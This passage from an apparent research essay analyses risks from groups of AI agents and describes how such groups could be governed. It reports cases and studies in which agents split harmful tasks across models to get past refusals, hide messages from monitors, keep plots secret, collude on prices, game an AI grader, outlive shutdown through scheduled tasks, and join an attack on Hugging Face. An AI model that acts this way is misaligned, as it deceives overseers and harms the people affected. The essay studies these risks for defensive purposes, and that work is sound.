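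Groups can also do harmful things that no member can or will do alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with 300 requests for computer code that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus was capable enough but refused, and never produced the code. Llama 2 70B complied, but its code was rarely good enough, so it succeeded at most about 3% of the time. When the researchers gave Opus the difficult but harmless part of the work, which it had no reason to refuse, and Llama the easy but harmful part, the two together succeeded 43% of the time.

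The gain varied a lot between pairs. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Opus. Combining Opus with a smaller Claude 3 model raised the rate to only 4%, presumably because both refused the harmful part. One AI model wrote the questions and another judged the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to dismiss. In other tests a weak model worked out which harmless questions to ask the strong one, so this kind of misuse doesn't require a person to divide up the work.

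Jones and colleagues point out that a set of identical copies offers no such advantage, since they all have the same skills and refuse the same requests. But copies can still differ in what they have access to, and one that can read customer records might combine with another that can make payments.

### Seven hundred agents and one secret

A single agent with a secret plan only has to control its own behaviour, but a group has to rely on every member that knows. Suppose that 700 agents, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, know of a plot against people, and that each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is

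0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009, or about 0.09%

If all 700 are copies that always make the same decision, either all of them report the plot or none do, and the plot stays secret 99% of the time.

Correlation is therefore decisive. When agents decide independently, each new member is another chance of exposure, so a large conspiracy is very hard to keep secret. When they all decide alike, new members add no risk, and a plot can recruit as many as it needs. What matters is the number of independent decisions, k, rather than the number of agents:

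chance of secrecy = 0.99ᵏ

If the 700 agents ran on ten different models, and all the copies of each model decided alike, the secret would still be kept 90% of the time. Using a few more models would help much less than making each model more likely to report. If each of the ten had a 30% chance of reporting, the secret would be kept only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

This can happen even if the copies aren't identical. Suppose that in 90% of situations no copy would report the plot, perhaps because it looks like ordinary work, and that in the other 10% each copy has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. Each copy's average chance of reporting is still 1%. But the plot stays secret in practically all of the first 90% of situations and practically none of the rest, so it stays secret about 90% of the time, even though copies in the same situation sometimes act differently.

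Real copies can disagree, as the DeepMind agents did about cheating. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human in the Hugging Face incident. Such silence would be very unlikely if each agent had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, but it doesn't prove that the agents' decisions were correlated, because each agent's chance may have been far below 1%.

The calculation also assumes that all 700 agents know about the plot. An orchestrator could instead give its subagents tasks that look harmless, as Jones and colleagues did with Opus. If only three agents understood the plan, it would stay secret 97% of the time, even if each decided independently whether to stay silent. But the orchestrator would have to do more of the planning itself.

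Plotters would also have to communicate without alerting anyone monitoring their messages. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 hid a message in ordinary text and got it past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The success rate rose when the sender and recipient shared background knowledge the overseer lacked. If attempts were independent, five messages would all get through only about 0.1% of the time at the 26% rate. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and copies of one model share more background knowledge than most people do.

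### Seizure, coalition and slow loss

The fourth step in the classical threat model is a planned seizure of power. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this moment a "treacherous turn", in which a system that seemed aligned in training reveals different priorities once deployed and capable enough. A group attempting this must be patient as well as secretive, because one member that acts too early exposes the rest. The same calculation applies to patience as to secrecy, so copies that decide alike are again better placed than agents that decide independently.

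In a coalition, AI systems with different goals agree to take power together and divide what they gain. They have to negotiate, so they may leave more evidence than a single planner would. They also have to trust one another to keep the agreement after they have won. People might survive if the coalition failed, but they could suffer badly if its members fought over the gains.

A slow loss of control, such as gradual disempowerment, can happen without anyone planning it. Grey and Segerie classify it as a systemic risk, one that comes from the way AI becomes part of society and doesn't require any single system to behave badly. Its effects may be visible for years without an obvious moment to sound the alarm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a network of agents might set the objectives and hire humans for narrow jobs that need special expertise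 or physical work. The presence of people in an organisation would then be poor evidence that people controlled it.

One of these routes can lead to another. If governments and companies had already handed control of power grids, payments and software updates to AI systems, a coalition would have much less left to seize. A coalition could also begin as an ordinary commercial arrangement between agents and become dangerous only as people came to depend on it.

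### What there is to shut down

Shutting down a single agent means stopping a process and keeping it stopped. A group's work may also exist in shared files, code, scheduled tasks and accounts with money in them. An operator could stop every running instance, only for a scheduled task to start a new one that reads the old plan and carries on.

Ending the work means stopping the instances, taking away their ability to start others, and keeping new instances from reading the old plans. Moving the records out of the agents' reach is probably better than deleting them, which would destroy evidence that investigators need. Blocking one route of communication may also not be enough. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, and that they began hiding messages in directory names after the company rebuilt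 the system they used.

Speed matters if running agents can start new ones. Let s be the number of new agents that each agent starts per hour, and T the average number of hours before an operator finds and stops it. Each agent then leaves behind

R = s × T

new agents. If each agent starts another every two hours and runs for three hours before someone stops it, R is 1.5 and the group grows. If operators need only one hour, R is 0.5 and the group dies out. Stopping 99% of a thousand agents leaves ten, and with an R of 1.5 these would be back to a thousand after about 11 generations. Cutting off all the agents at once, for example by cancelling a password they all use, avoids this problem.

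Sometimes a group is easier to stop than a single agent. If a developer runs every copy of a model on its own computers, it can switch them all off. It loses that ability once it publishes the weights, and Hammond and colleagues warn that people may be unable to curb such agents after release. In a market, no single company can stop everyone's agents. Stock exchanges partly solve this problem with automatic "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too sharply. A similar pause for AI agents would give people time to investigate, but it would work only if every important company took part, and society would have to manage without the agents in the meantime.

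### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can also cause harm without anything like the four classical steps. Hammond and colleagues distinguish between miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a worse outcome than one they could have agreed on. In collusion, agents cooperate although people want them to compete or to check one another.

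To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. American drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, while the Indian convention in the experiment was to pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same model without this training. Each had learned a sensible rule, and neither had the goal of blocking an ambulance. Failures like this should become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when they have no time to communicate.

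More capable agents may not reduce conflict, because the conflict comes from what they or their owners want. Hammond and colleagues report a test in which AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In another experiment, five language models made decisions for eight imaginary countries, and all five escalated conflicts even when peaceful options were available. A war that began this way could be catastrophic even if no AI system had tried to gain power over people. Both experiments were simulations with older models, so they show that such behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how today's systems would advise a real government.

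Collusion is the closest of the three to the classical threat model. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, their margins rose by 28% in areas with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. Drivers paid more, but the algorithms had no need to lie to anyone, seek more power or resist being switched off.

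An ability that reduces one of these problems can worsen another. Two agents that can make binding promises could prevent a war between their owners, or agree to deceive the people who supervise them both. Training agents to be generally cooperative is therefore risky unless they also learn when people don't want them to cooperate.

### Would AI systems check one another?

Many safety proposals depend on AI systems supervising, criticising or testing other AI systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a section of Drexler's 2019 report, asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligent system. It argues that people can easily prevent collusion among systems that only answer questions, and could therefore use them to work on AI safety.

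A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose n systems are considering a takeover that would succeed with probability q and bring them a total benefit of V, which they would share equally. People offer a reward of R to any system that exposes the plot. A selfish member does better by staying in the plot only if

q × V/n > R

If q is 10%, V is 1,000 and there are ten members, each can expect 10 from the takeover, so any reward above 10 should persuade it to inform. With a hundred members, a reward above 1 is enough. Each member also risks another informing first, which makes the plot even less attractive.

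Copies may be an exception. If each copy is satisfied as long as some copy gets the benefit, they don't have to divide it, so each values the plot at 100 however many take part. A reward of 10 then won't persuade any of them to confess. The calculation also assumes that the systems trust people to give the reward, and an AI has no reason to do so if it expects its developers to switch it off after it confesses.

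Hammond and colleagues suggest that more capable systems could read one another's code and so make promises that others can verify. If so, they might prevent betrayal altogether. A takeover by twenty systems that keep their promises to one another could be as bad for people as a takeover by one.

Drexler's proposal to vary the systems and limit their communication should make collusion harder, but Hammond and colleagues found very little research on how well it works. Systems may also attack their supervisors instead of bargaining with them. In one of Hammond and colleagues' experiments, a small model read documents describing how to trick an AI system into giving a high score, and then wrote film reviews. Without being told to, it tried the trick in 4% of cases when it believed that another AI would score the reviews, but never when it believed that a human would.

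A few AI supervisors with similar training are a weak safeguard because they may have little to gain by exposing one another. A larger, more varied group with separate rewards for honesty is more promising, but people would still have to design the arrangement and keep control of the rewards.

### Is power really spread out?

Having many AI agents can make power look more widely shared than it is. Imagine a thousand companies that each own their agents, but rely on three models with market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Economists measure this kind of concentration by adding up the squares of the shares. Dividing 1 by the result gives an effective number of models:

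1 / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.6

Power is spread over a thousand separately owned companies but fewer than three models. An error or hidden goal in the largest model, or a bad decision by the firm that trains it, would affect half of the companies at once.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Distributing the data centres would make it harder for one government to control them all. Wider access lets more people use a model without giving them any say in how its developer trains it.

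Responsibility is hard to trace in a system with no single agent. Tomašev and colleagues refer to the "problem of many hands", in which so many participants contribute to an outcome that it's difficult to hold any of them accountable. Hammond and colleagues note that it may already be unclear who is liable for one agent's actions if neither its developer nor its user could reasonably have expected them. With several agents, someone would also have to divide the blame. For catastrophic risk, the more urgent problem is that each participant may reasonably believe stopping the process is somebody else's job.

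### If a group acts as one, is anything new?

Those who expect a single agent can reasonably reply that, to take over, a group has to pursue one plan, keep it secret and choose when to act. A group that can't do these things is unlikely to take over, and one that can behaves like a single agent, so the classical threat model applies to it. On this view, the number of instances matters as little as the number of cells in a body does when predicting what a person will do.

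This reply is right about the most dangerous kind of group, especially copies that share a goal and make decisions in the same way. It also explains why collective agency matters for safety, since a group that people had thought of as separate tools could turn out to fit the single-agent model. But it leaves out important cases, such as agents that start a war by mistake and the companies in Critch's production web, which don't act as a single agent. A coalition might also act as one until it had taken power and then split up, so a model that gave it a single lasting goal would wrongly predict its later behaviour.

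Collusion in a market is an intermediate case. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes "agentic alignment drift", in which agents that each seem aligned on their own gradually come to collude as they interact. It cites experiments in which AI agents divided up a market without being told to. One could describe such agents as a group that wants high profits, but we couldn't infer from this whether the group would hide, gather more power or resist shutdown.

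Even where the single-agent threat model fits a group, the usual safeguards may not work. A developer can examine a system before release because the developer knows which system to examine. A group might form only after release, from agents that belong to different companies and have each passed their own tests. Pierucci and colleagues warn that audits of single agents cannot detect this drift. Also, no one company may have the records of all the agents involved.

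## What safety testing, oversight and law would have to cover

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it and publishes the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. These tests mostly show what the model does when it works alone. But the model may later run as thousands of instances, or alongside other companies' agents, and the harm may come from how they affect one another. The law has a similar gap because, as Reid and colleagues point out, it deals with harm by finding a person or company that had a duty and can be held responsible. When harm results from many individually reasonable actions, there may be no obvious person or company to hold responsible.

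### Testing the group

A failure in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, shows what tests of single agents can miss. Reid and colleagues report that four agents were organising an event in mid-2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people kept telling them that it didn't exist. A test of o3 alone might have revealed that it makes things up, but not that an empty file would convince the others. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the failure.

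The obvious remedy is to test the agents together. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and gradually making the test larger and more realistic. Testers would also introduce faults, such as a missing subagent or contradictory data, to see whether the group recovers.

Testing groups of agents can take a lot of compute. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). For a group of 100 agents, that means running 300,000 instances. Testing a smaller group would take less compute, but Flint and colleagues found that small and large groups of the same model can settle on opposite options.

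A company also can't test its agents alongside a rival's unless the rival cooperates. Reid and colleagues therefore propose requiring companies whose agents share a market to take part in joint tests. Even these tests would go out of date, because a booking agent might pass with a handful of competitors and, six months later, compete with dozens for the same reservations.

### One false invoice under three kinds of governance

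What people can test or investigate depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance, and the same problem gets harder with each one. Suppose an agent at the accounting software company pays a false invoice, and someone has to find out who was responsible.

In the first tier, singular governance, the company controls every agent involved. One agent read the invoice, another matched it to an order and a third paid it. The company can record what each agent did and name a person who answers for it. The investigation may still fail because the records have gaps, or because nobody can identify the decisive mistake even from complete records. If each agent acted reasonably on what it knew, there may be no decisive mistake, and the payment is then attributable only to the three agents together. That matters less here, because the company is responsible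 for all of them.

In the second tier, federated governance, the invoice came from a supplier's agent through a marketplace with agreed rules. Each company has records of only its own side of the transaction. The marketplace can require every agent to have an identity linked to its owner, and can keep a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company signs the log entries about its own agents. A signature commits the company to its account of events but doesn't prove the account is true, so the marketplace also needs a way to settle disputes.

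The third tier is the open environment, where the invoice came from an unknown agent on the internet. No authority can make every agent carry an identity, and an agent that cheats can return under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Nobody runs such a service for agents, and Reid and colleagues think no single organisation has both the authority and the funding to start one. They advise companies to treat unknown agents as untrustworthy and limit what their own agents can do with them.

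A company can also change tiers without noticing. If a customer uses an AI assistant to contact the company's support agent, a system the company controlled completely now includes an agent it doesn't govern.

### Who should be liable?

A law could place duties on a model's developer, the operator who runs the agents, or the group of agents itself. An individual instance is a poor choice because it owns nothing and may no longer exist when a case begins. The developer is a natural choice for faults that every copy shares, and the operator is a natural choice for what a team it put together does. Neither is clearly responsible for what happens in a market of agents with many owners.

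Tomašev and colleagues suggest corporate law as a model, because it can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. This would suit an orchestrated hierarchy, though its operator is often a company already. The model is harder to apply to agents with different owners, because a loose group of agents may lack a company's registered name, assets and directors, and its members may have changed before a court reaches a decision.

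Dividing liability among the owners of AI agents can leave each owner with too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose the agents of ten companies have a 10% chance of jointly causing $1,000,000 in damage, and any one company could prevent it by spending $20,000. The expected damage is $100,000, so prevention is worthwhile. But if the companies would split the damages equally, each expects to lose only $10,000, and none has a financial reason to spend $20,000. If the law instead made the operator of the marketplace the agents use liable for the whole amount, the operator would have a reason to pay for prevention or demand it from the companies.

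An insurer that covered all ten companies would have the same reason. Tomašev and colleagues want insurers to charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate safeguards. But insurers need to know how often agents fail, and Reid and colleagues say this data is scarce because companies worry about their reputations. A duty to report incidents would help insurers as well as regulators.

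### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, the outermost of which includes liability and insurance. Inside these layers, agents would trade in a "sandbox", an economy separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Everything that entered or left would pass through controlled gateways, and people would approve actions with important effects outside.

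| Layer | What it does | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Links agents to their owners, charges them for harm to others and pauses trading when activity looks abnormal | Agents may learn what triggers a pause and stay just below it |
| Standards for each agent | Admits only agents that meet standards for reliability, alignment and safe shutdown | Safety checks cost money, so safer agents may lose customers |
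| Monitoring | Looks for dangerous patterns across the whole market and lets independent overseers intervene | Agents may act faster than people can check |
| Regulation | Sets rules for liability and insurance, and stops any group from gaining too much power | Powerful people or agents may capture the enforcement system |

Market design could, for example, protect a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so it could be charged a fee that rises with the amount of duplication. But Tomašev and colleagues admit that duplication is sometimes useful, so someone would have to work out the value of information in each setting. They also suggest that agents deposit a bond before taking on risky tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI judge finds misconduct. They propose certificates that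 would help safer agents compete by letting them charge more.

The sandbox is hard to keep separate because it is economically valuable only if its agents can affect the world outside, and every connection that allows this could also let harm out. A company that wants its agents to pay bills and order goods has to open such connections, and if people must approve each action, they may get more requests than they can read. Strict separation therefore suits experiments better than commerce.

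Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one of the four layers to be sufficient, and they rely on the layers failing for different reasons. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous events, and the misses are independent, only 1 in 10,000 events gets past all four (0.1⁴). But if half of the events each layer misses are missed by all four, about 5% get through, which is 500 times as many.

This could happen if the agents, the monitors and the AI judges all ran on one model. Using different models may not help enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, reports that two models give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, the figure would be 33%.

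### Rules with an "or else"

Institutional AI, proposed by Pierucci and colleagues, relies less on separation and more on penalties. A public document called a manifest lists what agents must and must not do, and what happens if they disobey. A monitoring program compares the agents' logged actions and messages with these rules. When it finds a violation, a second program changes the agent's official standing, for example by issuing a warning, a fine or a suspension. A "governance graph" defines every possible standing and what moves an agent from one to another.

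Pierucci and colleagues contrast rules that carry penalties with training and prompts, which tell an agent how to behave but attach no formal penalty. An agent may override that guidance when it conflicts with another goal. A rule with a penalty can work without anyone knowing what the agent wants, as long as the penalty outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. The researchers prove that no agent has a reason to break the rules on its own if the penalty is larger than the most any agent could gain by doing so.

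The proof assumes that every violation leads to a penalty. If the monitor catches only a share p of violations, the penalty has to be large enough that

p × S > gain from breaking the rule

The proof also does not cover agents that break the rules together. In the earlier price war, two companies had cut their prices to 40 and each earned 10,000 a month. Suppose a rule forbids them to charge more than 40. Neither would gain by breaking the rule alone, because it would lose its customers to the other, so even a fine of 1 meets the proof's condition. But if both raise their prices to 50, each earns 20,000 a month. To deter this, the fine has to exceed the extra 10,000 a month, and if the monitor catches only half the violations, the fine has to exceed 20,000.

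A penalty also has to influence someone's decisions. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so the threat of a later suspension might not have changed its behavior. A fine is more likely to influence the owner, who can lose money and choose a different agent next time. Institutional AI therefore needs reliable links between agents and their owners, which open environments lack.

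Pierucci and colleagues recognise that human institutions depend on conscience, emotion and concern for reputation as well as formal penalties, and that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. They conclude that formal penalties are even more necessary for AI. But the lack of an equivalent is also a reason to expect penalties to work less well on AI agents than on people, because nothing else would restrain an agent that expected to escape detection.

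### Should agents be free to communicate?

Isolating agents from one another stops them from passing on ways to cheat or false beliefs, and it keeps their answers independent when several of them check the same work. But it protects people only while the agents stay isolated. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but they found a way to communicate where nobody was monitoring them.

Reid and colleagues recommend channels that people monitor, as do the researchers who ran Google DeepMind's cheating experiment. They also recommend that agents fill in forms with fixed fields where possible instead of writing free text, which reduces misunderstandings and leaves less room to fix prices. However, an invoice form may have no field for reporting that an invoice looks false. If people want agents to report misconduct, they have to provide a place for reports and someone to read them.

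Having people read every message and file is impractical. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to read the 70,000 from the Hugging Face incident. AI systems would have to do most of the reading, with people checking what they flag. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting how much each human reviewer has to check and slowing the agents down when the queue grows too long. They also suggest inserting known errors to test whether reviewers notice them. A company that slowed its agents could lose business to one that didn't, so a marketplace or regulator might have to impose the limit on every company.

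Monitoring can also become less reliable if developers reward agents for messages that a monitor approves of, because the agents may learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the monitor's scores out of training. This takes restraint, because developers who discover misconduct will be tempted to train it away.

Open channels create a further problem when agents belong to different companies, because agents often reveal private information while trying to be helpful, for instance by explaining why their owner can't accept an offer. Rival companies would probably want an independent overseer to read the messages without showing them to competitors.

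A reasonable compromise is to isolate agents whose independent judgement matters, such as auditors, and give the others monitored channels with somewhere to complain.

### Is it enough to align each model?

If every agent refused to cause harm, people would need these institutions much less. A commenter in the online discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* argues that aligning individual AIs has to come first. The commenter thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because each cared more about its goal than about the law, not because of any group dynamic.

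The comment appeared before the investigators published their findings, which partly support it. Most of the agents seem to have joined because they expected the attack to be useful to them. But they depended on login details that another agent had found, and some were doing tasks that another agent had assigned, so the group did affect what its members could do and what some of them chose to do.

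Starting with the model also has practical advantages. Most instances share a few sets of weights, so a developer can correct a very large number of agents by correcting one model. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one model may be less likely to work at cross purposes, though a mistake in the correction would reach all of them too. More reliable agents also start fewer chains of errors. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, Barrak studied teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

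The case for going further is that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default" (Pierucci and colleagues). An agent that keeps prices high because its rivals do the same may be serving its owner faithfully. Reid and colleagues note that companies usually profit when their agents collude, while customers bear the cost, so the owner has little reason to correct it. A developer could train its model to refuse to collude, but an agent that sees only a list of prices may not be able to tell whether it is colluding.

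Better training is therefore most promising for harm that an agent can recognise. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the attack was outside their task, and a stronger tendency to stop or tell someone could have helped. When no agent has enough information to recognise the harm, someone has to watch the whole market and be able to halt it. No single operator can do this when a failure spreads across several markets. Reid and colleagues also say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for ordering a halt that interrupts other companies' business.
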